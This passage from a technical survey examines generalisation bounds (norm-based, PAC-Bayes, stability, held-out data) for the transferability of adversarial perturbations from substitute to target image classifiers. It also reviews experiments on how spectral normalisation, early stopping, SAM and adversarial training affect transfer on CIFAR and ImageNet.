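The first three rows leave out the substitute. If the substitute has the same three orthogonal layers and τ = 0.5, the published term L_w·R_w/τ² is 12 times as large as R_V and adds about 280,000.

More data would eventually help, but the amounts needed are unrealistic. The target's term falls to 1 at about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ images, and the bound from counting weights falls to 1 at about nine million. The weight-counting bound can be informative for very small substitutes. For example, it is 0.45 with 1,000 weights, 50,000 images and a logarithmic factor of about 20.

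When the right-hand side is 23,000, the inequality holds for every loss between 0 and 1, even though the proof contains errors. Those errors would matter in practice only for networks and samples where the published bound is below 1.

### What a vacuous bound can still suggest

A bound that is far too large can still rank networks correctly if the quantity inside it rises and falls with the true gap. Bartlett and colleagues use their bound this way. They divide each example's margin by the network's complexity and compare the resulting distributions, rather than using the bound to predict the error. On this scale, the handwritten digits of MNIST look much easier than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, looks about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The number of weights could not distinguish true labels from random ones, because the network is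 the same in both cases.

This supports the product of the spectral norms more than it supports the rest of the formula. Bartlett and colleagues repeated the experiments with three different matrix norms in the factor that measures the spread of each layer's weights, and the results hardly changed. In the example with orthogonal layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1, so the capacity of 2,600 comes entirely from the spread factor.

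A large change in such a bound can also come with little or no change in performance. Farnia and colleagues report that, under ordinary training, spectral normalisation tightened their bounds for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 100, but test accuracy was 79% with and without it. For adversarial training with the one-step attack and PGD, the bounds tightened by a factor of about 100,000, and accuracy on perturbed test images rose by roughly ten percentage points. They also trained a version of AlexNet with smooth ELU activations on the penalised attack, the combination closest to the assumptions of Wang and Farnia's theorem. Its accuracy on perturbed test images was 60% with and without spectral normalisation.

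For transferred attacks, the norm-based bound is smaller when the substitute has small spectral norms, and the bound from counting weights is smaller when the substitute has few weights. At realistic sizes, both bounds are too large to show which property matters more.

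## What held-out data, PAC-Bayes and stability arguments give

The simplest bound on an attack's success comes from data that were not used in training or in choosing the attack. This bound does not require a covering argument.

### Fresh data for a fixed pair of networks

Suppose a researcher trains a substitute and chooses an attack and one target. They then draw m new labelled examples, perturb each one separately and count how many the target misclassifies. Neither the attack nor the target depends on the new examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly.

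For m = 10,000, the measured and true error rates differ by at most 0.014 with 95% confidence. This holds for networks of any size, including those with ReLU activations and bias terms, and for attacks such as PGD in a norm ball. In the earlier example, an attack fooled its target on 60% of the design images and 52% of new ones. If the 52% was measured on 10,000 new images, the true drop is between 6.6 and 9.4 percentage points, with the same confidence.

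Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the error rate is close to 0 or 1. John Langford's 2005 test-set bound uses the exact binomial distribution instead, and *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) calls it essentially perfectly tight. If a target labels all 10,000 perturbed images correctly, this bound limits its true error to 0.03% with 95% confidence, while the one-sided Hoeffding limit is 1.2%.

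The test requires the target's answers on all m inputs. An attacker who cannot query the target can only test stand-in targets, and will usually want several. If the attacker chooses all the substitute-target pairs before the fresh data arrive, the union bound covers them all at once. Twenty substitutes and fifty targets make 1,000 pairs, which raises the limit from 0.014 to 0.023. A million pairs raise it to 0.030.

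The transferability score is harder to test because it takes the minimum over every network in the target class. The lowest loss on a finite list of targets is only an upper bound on this minimum. If one listed network has an error of 10% on the perturbed data, the score is at most about 10%, but an unlisted network might have an error of 1%. Tests on a list can therefore show that an attack is weak against the class, but not that it is strong.

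Fresh data bound the gap in the direction an attacker needs. Because the scheme is now fixed, the one-sided limit for the best-answering target applies. With 10,000 fresh points, the score on them exceeds the population score by at most 0.012, however large the target class is. To use this bound, the attacker must know the lowest loss that any network in the class reaches on those points. A large network may be able to memorise them all, which would put this loss near zero and make the guarantee useless.

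### Averaging over noisy weights

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks trained on the same data that the bound uses. They describe a random network instead of a single one. Before seeing the sample, the researcher picks a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, they pick a second distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus random noise. For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds for all choices of Q simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − ω:

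average expected loss ≤ average sample loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ω)) / (2n) )

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If P gives equal probability to N functions and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is log N, the same term that appears in the union bound.

For normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Suppose training moves the weights a distance of 10 from the centre of the prior, and n = 50,000. With σ = 0.1 the square-root term is 0.22, even if the network has millions of weights. With σ = 0.01 it is 2.2, which makes the bound vacuous. More noise tightens the bound but damages the network. In a layer of 500 × 500 weights, noise with σ = 0.1 has a spectral norm of about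 4.5, enough to swamp a weight matrix of norm 1.

Behnam Neyshabur and others found a way to turn a bound for the noisy network into one for the original network, and Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) restate it in *S2O*. The noise must leave every output within θ/4 of its original value with probability at least 1/2. The bound then holds for the original network if the sample error counts every example with a margin of at most θ as a mistake. The bound depends on spectral norms because they limit how much the noise grows from layer to layer.

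### Bounds for adversarially trained networks

Farnia and colleagues used this method to bound the error of a network under attacks computed on that same network. For k layers with h units each, inputs of length at most b and perturbations of length at most ε, their bounds have the form

error on new perturbed data ≤ share of the perturbed sample with margin at most θ + O( (b + ε)·k·L_w·(1 + A)·√( h·log(kh)·F / (θ²n) ) )

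apart from a smaller logarithmic term. F adds up, over the layers, the sum of squared weights divided by the squared spectral norm. The bounds also require that each layer's spectral norm be within a fixed factor of the geometric mean of all of them. A is the extra cost of the attack, and it differs greatly between the three attacks they studied:

- For the one-step attack, A = (ε/κ)·L_w·S_w, where κ is the assumed minimum length of the loss gradient.
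- For PGD with r steps of size α, A = (α/κ)·L_w·S_w·(1 + q + … + q^(r−1)), with q = (2α/κ)·L_w·S_w.
- For the penalised attack, A = L_w·S_w/(λ − L_w·S_w), and L_w/λ replaces ε in the first factor.

Suppose a network has three layers of norm 1, and the attack has the perturbation length of 2.44 and the 15 PGD steps that Farnia and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The gradient's length is at most L_w = 1, so κ is at most 1.

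| Attack | Factor 1 + A |
|---|---|
| One-step, ε = 2.44 | at least 8.3 |
| PGD, ε = 2.44, 15 steps | at least 23,000 |
| Penalised, λ = 6 | 2 |

The PGD factor is large because q is about 2 here, so the bound allows the effect of a weight change to double at each step. The penalised attack's factor is small partly because the attack hardly moves the input.

Jin and colleagues report that a 2023 theorem by Xiao and others removes A. The theorem covers the strongest attack in the norm ball and allows ReLU activations. This is possible because robust error depends only on the worst margin in the ball. If a change in the weights changes no output in the ball by more than t, it changes the worst margin by at most 2t, even if the worst point moves to the other side of the ball. Jin and colleagues extend the result to noise that is correlated between weights, and derive from it a training penalty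 on such correlations.

These bounds are still large. For three orthogonal 500 × 500 layers, with b = 30, n = 50,000, θ = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, the O(·) term is about 1,000 even with A = 0.

All of these bounds concern f_w(x + δ_w(x, y)), where one set of weights w determines both the attack and the classifier. Transfer concerns f_v(x + δ_w(x, y)), with a different network v. Wang and Farnia draw the same distinction between their theorem and earlier work on adversarial training. The published bounds also serve the defender, since they limit how much higher the error can be on new data than on the training data. The 2023 improvement does not carry over to transfer, because when the worst point jumps, the substitute's highest loss hardly changes, but the target receives a different input and its loss may change completely.

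### A PAC-Bayes bound for the transferability gap

None of these papers applies PAC-Bayes to the transferability gap, but a bound follows from the idea behind the weight-counting argument. Suppose the attacker draws the substitute's weights w from Q and computes δ_w by some fixed rule, such as PGD from a fixed starting point. For each w, let v°(w) be the target with the lowest expected loss against δ_w, which again does not depend on the sample. The PAC-Bayes theorem can therefore treat its loss on the perturbed inputs as the loss of w itself. The theorem holds in both directions, and the sample loss of v°(w) minus its expected loss is an upper limit on the gap, so

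average of gap(δ_w) over Q ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ω)) / (2n) )

The argument doesn't assume smoothness or limit the size of the target class. However, its bound holds on average over randomly perturbed substitutes, not for the one the attacker trained. It would extend to the trained substitute only if adding noise to the weights barely changed the transferred losses, which again requires a stable attack.

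### Replacing one training example

Stability arguments bound generalisation error using a property of the training algorithm instead of the class of networks it might produce. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example changes the resulting network's expected loss on any input by at most β. The average generalisation error is then at most β. This is because replacing a training example with a fresh one and retraining changes the expected loss on the original example by at most β. The retrained network has never seen that example, so its average loss on it equals its average loss on new data.

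Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, apply this to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. Let s be the sum of all step sizes. Let G be the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights, and H the rate at which the weight gradient changes with the input. If the loss is convex in the weights and the steps are small enough, adversarial training satisfies

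average generalisation error ≤ 2·G·s·(H·ε + G/n)

With G = H = s = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound for ordinary training (ε = 0) is 0.00004. With ε = 0.01 it is 0.02, and more data would hardly reduce it. The extra term arises because the perturbation from a norm-ball attack can jump by up to 2ε, which can change the weight gradient by up to 2Hε.

Xiao and colleagues also give examples in which replacing one training example must move the trained weights by an amount that grows with ε and does not shrink with n. They use the extra term to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images falls while accuracy on perturbed training images is still rising. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and street-number images, robust overfitting began around the 100th pass through the data. With a constant step size, test accuracy fell faster for larger ε. Averaging the weights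 over the whole training run halves their bound.

The term in ε disappears if the attacker's problem is strongly concave, as it is for the penalised attack under Wang and Farnia's condition on λ. The adversarial loss is then smooth in the weights, and the bound again shrinks like 1/n. Xiao and colleagues consider strong concavity unrealistic for the attacks used in practice. Their bound for non-convex losses, the relevant case for neural networks, still contains the term.

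Applying stability to transfer would require three results. The first is that replacing one example moves the substitute's weights only slightly, and the second is that a small change in the weights moves each perturbation only slightly. The corrected stability lemma gives the second result for smooth substitutes. For one fixed target, these two results are enough to bound the average gap. For the substitute with three orthogonal layers, inputs of length 30 and λ = 6, a target's loss changes by at most about 38 per unit of distance in the weights. The convex result for ordinary training does not apply here, because the loss of a multi-layer network is not convex in its weights. If it did apply with s = 1, replacing one example would move the weights by about 0.002, and the average gap would be at most 0.08.

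The third link concerns the target network that best answers the attack, which the transferability score depends on. A slight change in the attack can make a different network the best answer, so the loss on a particular example could change sharply even though the score barely moves. A proof would have to show that the best answer is stable, or avoid relying on that stability.

### A classifier that generalises although uniform convergence fails

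Uniform convergence can give a nearly vacuous bound even for a simple classifier that works well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct an example with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has two parts:

- The informative part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
- The noisy part has D independent normal coordinates, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

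A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds y·x to the weights for every training example. Its weights on the informative part become 2n·u, and its weights on the noisy part become the sum of the sampled noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is correct when y times its output is positive. For D = 1,000·n, the contributions to that product are roughly as follows:

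| Input | Informative part | Noisy part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, with standard deviation 1 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier labels the training examples correctly and errs on only about 4 in 100,000 new ones. Yet it misclassifies every training example once the sign of the example's noisy part is reversed. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A two-sided uniform bound has to cover every classifier the algorithm might learn, on every sample outside a small excluded set. That set must be the same for all classifiers, so it cannot exclude the reversed sample of each one. The bound therefore has to allow for a classifier whose error is near 0 on the distribution but 1 on a sample. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the bound is at least 1 − ε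 whenever the generalisation error is at most ε, even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in this example.

They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them.

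Norm-based bounds can also get worse with more training data, because the norms of the trained network can grow. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, the number of training examples. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bound of Bartlett and colleagues rose at least as fast as n^(0.68). The problem was less severe when each update used more examples. Spectral normalisation caps the spectral norms and so prevents this growth, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation.

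### Whether the example carries over to attack schemes

Nagarajan and Kolter do not study attacks, but their example applies to the last step of Wang and Farnia's proof. That step replaces the transferability gap with the largest difference, over all targets, between sample loss and expected loss. If the perturbation is zero and the target class contains the linear classifiers from the example, then for almost any sample the class includes the classifier learned from that sample with its noise reversed. This classifier misclassifies the whole actual sample but almost no new data, so the largest difference is close to 1. The transferability gap of the zero perturbation is still at most 0.039 for n = 1,000, as before.

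Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not rule out a one-sided bound on how far the expected loss exceeds the sample loss, which is what matters for a classifier. An attacker needs to bound how far the sample loss exceeds the expected loss, and that bound fails here. The weight-counting and PAC-Bayes arguments avoid this failure because they involve only the target with the lowest expected loss.

The example does not show a similar failure for the substitute. In a Euclidean norm ball, a linear substitute shifts every input of a class by the same vector, so its attack cannot treat memorised points differently. Against a fixed linear target, the substitute affects the errors only through how much this shift lowers the target's margins. Uniform convergence over a single threshold is easy to establish. For n = 1,000, the empirical and true error rates differ by at most 0.043 across all thresholds,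 with 95% confidence.

A deep substitute could behave differently. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn simple decision boundaries with many tiny irregularities around the training points, and an attack computed from gradients might inherit these irregularities. Proving a failure would require a substitute whose attack transfers equally well on its own sample and on new data, but far better on another equally likely sample.

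More generally, Wang and Farnia say that uniform convergence, on which their bounds rest, cannot directly capture how generalisation and optimisation interact. They suggest extending the analysis to networks with far more weights than training examples, to learn how benign overfitting affects transfer. In benign overfitting, a model fits even the noise in its training data but still predicts well.

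### Non-vacuous bounds in 2026

In the linear example, setting the weights on the noisy part to zero gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original. To connect a simple model's bound to the original network, Bazinet and colleagues train a second model that is simple enough to have a tight bound, and measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled held-out data. The original network's error is at most the second model's error plus the rate of disagreement, with an allowance for chance in both. They call the second model a surrogate, but it is unrelated to an attacker's substitute.

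They tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The bounds hold with 99% confidence:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Norm-based bound | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Certified model trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Certified model compressed to few bits | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Certified model with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |

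These results depend mostly on held-out data. The tightest bounds come from models trained on a random part of the training set, with the remaining examples acting as a test set. For the PAC-Bayes result on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained the model on 60% or 70% of the training data and used it as the centre of the prior. Later training barely changed the model, and the divergence was only 1.6. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 test images would limit the ResNet-18's error to 7.4% at the same confidence.

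The certificates apply to clean inputs. To adapt them to transferred attacks, a researcher would measure how often the target and the certified model disagree on perturbed inputs. An attack scheme δ(x, y) needs the correct label of each input, so this would require labelled held-out data, which the researcher could use to measure the target's error under the attack directly.

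## What the experiments measured

Alongside their theorem, Wang and Farnia report experiments testing whether regularising the substitute model makes its perturbations transfer better. It does in every comparison in their main tables, but it is less clear whether better generalisation is the reason.

### The design

The experiments use small colour images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The substitutes are two convolutional networks, AlexNet and Inception, and the targets are VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Wang and Farnia trained the substitutes adversarially with PGD and the targets on clean images. They split each training set in half, using one half for the substitute and the other for the target, so that the two networks could not overfit to the same images.

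The researchers then used the substitute's gradients to perturb test images, with a one-step attack, an iterated version of it, or 15-step PGD. The transferability rate counts only images that the target labelled correctly before the perturbation, since ordinary mistakes would otherwise look like successful attacks.

The accuracy gap in these experiments is the substitute's accuracy on perturbed training images minus its accuracy on perturbed test images. An unregularised AlexNet on CIFAR-10, for example, correctly labelled 99.9% of the perturbed training images but only 45.4% of the perturbed test images, a gap of 54.5 percentage points.

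One of the two regularisation methods is spectral normalisation, which rescales weight matrices whose spectral norm exceeds a limit β. With β = 1, for example, it divides a matrix of spectral norm 4 by 4. The other method, early stopping, ends training when the network does best on a separate validation set, instead of after the full 100 passes through the data. Wang and Farnia used 30% of the original test images for validation and the other 70% to measure accuracy.

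### The main results

Spectral normalisation with β = 1 cut the accuracy gap for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 54.5 to 34.2 points and raised the transferability rate against VGG-16 from 10.5% to 16.2%. For Inception, early stopping cut the gap from 51.7 to 7.3 points and raised the rate from 12.7% to 19.8%. The rates against ResNet-18 were slightly lower but rose by similar amounts. The target still correctly labelled about 80% of the images under the best of these attacks.

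Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples (Supplementary Material)*, add two checks. First, they repeated the count using only perturbed images that both the regularised and the unregularised substitute still labelled correctly. On these images, spectral normalisation raised AlexNet's rate against VGG-16 from 3.7% to 7.7%, so the improvement is not limited to perturbations that fool the substitute. Second, they trained substitutes and targets on the same data, and spectral normalisation still raised the rate for Inception under PGD from 12.9% to 18.3%.

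The accuracy gap can shrink because accuracy falls on the training data or because it rises on the test data. With early stopping, Inception's accuracy on perturbed training images fell from 97.0% to 59.1%, while its accuracy on perturbed test images rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. About 38 of the 44 points by which the gap shrank came from the drop in training accuracy.

### A smaller gap does not always mean more transfer

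If the accuracy gap controlled transfer, reducing the gap more should increase transfer more. The next table compares the two methods for PGD attacks on VGG-16. All changes are in percentage points, relative to an unregularised substitute.

| Data and substitute | Spectral normalisation: gap | Spectral normalisation: transfer | Early stopping: gap | Early stopping: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
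| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | −20.3 | +5.7 | −51.8 | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | −25.0 | +4.6 | −44.4 | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | −18.8 | +9.4 | −67.3 | +4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Inception | −10.8 | +2.7 | −50.9 | +4.7 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | −9.9 | +6.5 | −27.7 | +4.5 |
| SVHN, Inception | −22.7 | +14.6 | −28.4 | +9.1 |

Early stopping reduced the gap more than spectral normalisation in all six cases, but spectral normalisation raised transfer more in three of them. In a fourth, AlexNet on CIFAR-10, early stopping left a gap of 6.1 points and spectral normalisation left one of 34.2. Their transferability rates were nearly the same, at 15.4% for early stopping and 16.2% for spectral normalisation, a difference within the reported margins of error.

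The results for different values of β separate the gap from transfer more clearly. These are the figures for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack in the maximum norm:

| Limit β | Accuracy gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 56.5 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 58.0 | 12.8% |
| 1.6 | 63.2 | 14.6% |
| 1.3 | 61.0 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 48.7 | 19.9% |

The transferability rate rises each time the limit gets tighter, while the gap goes up and down. At β = 1.3, both are higher than without regularisation.

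Wang and Farnia report results at every value of β for seven combinations of substitute and attack on CIFAR-10. When β falls from 2 to 1.6, the accuracy gap grows in five of the seven, but transfer to both targets rises in all seven. Transfer keeps rising for each combination as β falls to 1.3 and then to 1. At the loose limit of β = 3, five of the seven transfer slightly less than the unregularised substitute.

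On CIFAR-100, the tightest limit did not always give the most transfer. The main table labels every regularised row β = 1, but the supplementary figures show that the Inception rows for CIFAR-100 use β = 1.3. With the one-step attack, β = 1 gives a smaller gap than β = 1.3 (48.4 points against 55.8) but less transfer to VGG-16 (25.0% against 31.3%). Transfer to ResNet-18 is slightly higher, at 29.0% against 27.5%. ResNet-18 has the higher transfer rate of the two targets at β = 1 but the lower at β = 1.3, so the columns in the β = 1 row may be swapped. If so, β = 1 would give less transfer to both targets despite its smaller gap.

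### Errors in the published tables

For the one-step attack on SVHN, AlexNet and Inception have identical accuracies, gaps and transferability rates at every setting except β = 3. Two architectures are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places by chance. The numbers probably belong to Inception, because the shared transferability rate against VGG-16 without regularisation is 13.4%, which is close to Inception's unregularised rate of 13.6% in the separate early-stopping runs, where AlexNet's was 15.7%. AlexNet's spectral-normalisation results for this attack seem to be missing.

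One table gives a transferability rate of 0.995 from an unregularised Inception network to VGG-16 when both networks share their training data. This looks like a misprint. The rate for ResNet-18 in the same row is 0.108, and a rate of 0.995 would mean that spectral normalisation cut transfer to VGG-16 from 99.5% to 17.6%. Another table gives 0.010 for what appears to be the same setting, which also looks like a misprint.

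A third table is meant to show how early stopping affects images that both substitutes still label correctly, but its VGG-16 column repeats the spectral-normalisation results and its ResNet-18 column repeats the VGG-16 rates for all images. Results for these images are therefore available only for spectral normalisation. None of these errors affects the PGD results in the comparison of the two methods above.

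### Whether the experiments test the theorem

The experiments measure the substitute's accuracy gap, not the transferability gap that the theorem bounds. A substitute could overfit badly and still produce perturbations that fool the target as often on new data as on the sample.

The design would have allowed a more direct test. The target learned from the other half of the data, so the substitute's training images are new to it. The target's error on perturbed versions of these images, minus its error on perturbed test images, would be a version of the transferability gap for one fixed target.

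Wang and Farnia report only the error on test images and infer from it whether the attacks generalise better. They reason that stronger regularisation makes the attack weaker on the training data, so if it works better on test data, its generalisation must have improved. They do not report how well the attacks transfer on the training images, so the weakening on training data is an assumption.

The missing measurement could also distinguish between two explanations for why regularisation might improve transfer. If overfitting to the sample limits transfer from an unregularised substitute, its perturbations should transfer well on its training images and noticeably worse on test images, and regularisation should narrow the difference. If regularisation instead produces perturbations that suit other networks better, transfer should rise by similar amounts on both sets.

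The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Their norm-ball attacks use perturbations much larger than the smoothness condition allows. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an average CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of about 30, so the 5% Euclidean budget is roughly 1.5. That is about nine times the cap of 0.167 for three layers of norm 1 and τ = 0.5. The standard versions of AlexNet and Inception also use ReLU and max pooling, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

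The targets are fixed networks, not best responses to the attack. Early stopping also has no direct counterpart in the theorem. It might work by keeping the weight norms from growing, but Wang and Farnia do not report the norms of the stopped networks.

The results support regularising the substitute in practice, at least in these settings, but do not confirm the theorem's explanation of why it works. Several other studies offer explanations that do not rely on the accuracy gap.

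### Flat regions of the loss

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied why early stopping helps. They trained ResNet-50 substitutes on clean CIFAR-10 images and, after every pass through the data, tested how well perturbations made with the substitutes transferred to ten other networks. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after pass 50 and again after pass 100. Transfer to every target peaked between passes 51 and 55 and was lower at the end of training.

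When Gubri and colleagues moved the learning rate cut to pass 75, 100 or 125, transfer peaked just after the new cut. With a constant learning rate, there was no peak. This suggests that transfer did not depend only on how long the network had trained.

They link the peak to sharpness, which measures how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change. Sharpness dropped abruptly at each cut in the learning rate and then slowly increased, while transfer declined. They describe late training as a descent into deep, narrow holes in the loss, where the network's internal representation becomes too specific to produce perturbations that work on other models.

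To test this idea, they trained substitutes with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The network therefore settles where the loss is low throughout a neighbourhood. These are the average transferability rates for a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, that is, 4 of the 255 brightness steps:

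| Training of the ResNet-50 substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Early stopping | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |

Perturbations from substitutes trained with SAM for the full training time still transfer much better than those from early-stopped substitutes, so long training does not by itself make a substitute poor.

Gubri and colleagues also argue that better generalisation on clean data does not explain the improvement. On ImageNet, perturbations from a ResNet-18 trained using SAM with ρ = 0.3 transferred better than those from an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, but the SAM model had lower test accuracy (67.9% against 69.8%). This is good evidence that test accuracy does not determine transfer, but weaker evidence about the gap between training and test accuracy, because strong regularisation can shrink that gap by lowering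 training accuracy even more than test accuracy.

Their weight decay experiment is more relevant to the gap. Weight decay is also a regulariser, but increasing it beyond the value used for the targets reduced transfer. So regularisation does not always improve a substitute, and the kind matters.

### Smooth losses and aligned gradients

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain transfer by two properties that also appear in a lower bound on transfer between models. One is the smoothness of the substitute's loss as a function of the input, which they measure by the loss's strongest curvature at each image, averaged over the data. (Sharpness concerns changes in the weights.) The other is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the substitute and the target.

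A perturbation that follows the substitute's gradient also raises the target's loss if the two models' gradients are similar. If the loss is smooth, the gradient stays nearly constant as the perturbation grows, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image still raises it farther away.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 substitutes on CIFAR-10 in many ways. Some used data augmentation, which alters the training images or labels. Mixup, for instance, blends two images and their labels, and Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Others had a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The table gives the attacks' success rates against VGG-16. An untargeted attack succeeds if VGG-16 gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if that label is the one the attacker chose.

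| Training of the substitute | Untargeted, budget 4/255 | Targeted, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 53.5% |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Cutmix, strongest setting | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial training | 50.3% | 74.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 55.6% | 86.7% |
| SAM | 64.3% | 90.9% |

In the reported experiments, the strong augmentations with the smallest accuracy gaps gave the worst transfer. This is the clearest evidence against a general rule that smaller gaps improve transfer. Augmentation helps a network generalise, but it also changes the data the network learns from, so its gradients align less well with those of a target trained on ordinary images.

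Across all their substitutes, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between gradient similarity and the untargeted success rate against VGG-16 at a budget of 4/255. The correlation was 0.61 for smoothness and 0.03 for the substitute's clean accuracy. At 16/255, the correlation fell to 0.82 for similarity and rose to 0.77 for smoothness, as one would expect if smoothness matters more for larger perturbations. Together the two properties accounted for about 90% of the variation in success rate at either budget. The analysis did not include the accuracy gap, so we can't tell from it how much the gap would add.

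Neither property is sufficient alone. Input-gradient penalties produced smoother losses than SAM, but perturbations from models trained with SAM usually transferred better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, those from models trained with input-gradient penalties usually transferred better. In most tests on both datasets, combining SAM with a penalty on the gradients of the network's outputs worked better than SAM alone.

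Zhang and colleagues suggest that spectral normalisation helps because it makes the loss smoother. The product of the spectral norms limits the size of the input gradient, so smaller norms tend to flatten the network's response. This would explain why transfer in Wang and Farnia's experiments follows β more closely than it follows the accuracy gap. It remains a conjecture for those networks, since nobody has reported their curvature or how similar their gradients are to those of the targets.

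Smoothness matters in Wang and Farnia's theorem because it keeps the attack stable when the substitute's weights change. Zhang and colleagues make a different argument, which concerns a single trained substitute and would apply even if the attacker had unlimited data.

### Substitutes trained to resist attacks

All the substitutes in Wang and Farnia's main tables went through adversarial training. Their supplement also includes normally trained Inception networks, with these transferability rates for PGD attacks on VGG-16:

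| Regularisation | Normally trained substitute | Adversarially trained substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.2% | 15.1% |
| Early stopping | 11.3% | 19.8% |

Adversarial training alone raised transfer by 8.2 points, more than spectral normalisation did for either kind of substitute. The two regularisers still helped after adversarial training, so they do more than duplicate its effect.

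*Defense That Attacks*, a study of 36 architectures by Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), found the same advantage on ImageNet. Its transfer tests used four architectures as substitutes and eight as targets, each with and without adversarial training. Attacks from normally trained substitutes reduced the average accuracy of normally trained targets to 32.9%, and attacks from adversarially trained substitutes reduced it to 26.6%. The difference was much larger for adversarially trained targets, whose accuracy was 48.1% under attacks from normally trained substitutes and 13.2% under attacks from adversarially trained ones.

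Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. For an image of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on regions such as the head, body and legs, while its normally trained counterpart relied more on feather texture and background. Perturbing an object's main parts should affect many networks, because they all need those parts to recognise it. Wang and Farnia observed something similar in their regularised substitutes, whose perturbations had sharper edges, less background noise and more strength near the centre of the image.

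These results seem to conflict with those of Fenaux and colleagues, who found that unhardened substitutes worked far better than hardened ones against unhardened CIFAR-10 targets. The strength of the adversarial training may explain part of the difference. Awad and colleagues trained with a small budget of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues found that small budgets improve a substitute while large ones can make it worse. They tested ImageNette perturbations on Alibaba Cloud's image-recognition service with an attack budget of 8/255. The success rate was 18.6% for an ordinary substitute, 35.0% after adversarial training with a small budget and 15.6% after training with a budget five times as large.

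Their explanation is that even a small training budget makes the loss much smoother. Increasing the budget further adds little smoothness but continues to reduce gradient similarity. An attacker who chose the most robust substitute could therefore produce a worse attack.

### What counts as transfer

Measured transfer also depends on the attack algorithm. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum and gradients from nearby points to the iterated fast gradient attack raised its success rate against VGG-16 from 36.5% to 70.8%. Both versions used the same ResNet-50 substitute, so the substitute's accuracy gap cannot explain the difference.

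The one-step attack fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of the images, more often than the plain iterated attack did, but it fooled ResNet-50 itself on only 49.2%, compared with 99.6% for the iterated attack. The iterated attack evidently overfits to one network rather than to a sample. The benchmark also found that some newer attacks do not beat older ones under equal conditions, because the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

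A high transfer success rate may not show that two networks share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse many networks, whatever their gradients. They recommend a budget of 4/255 for the main test and targeted attacks as a second test, since general damage rarely produces one particular wrong label. They count only images that every network in the comparison labels correctly before the attack. When targets differ in robustness, they divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target.

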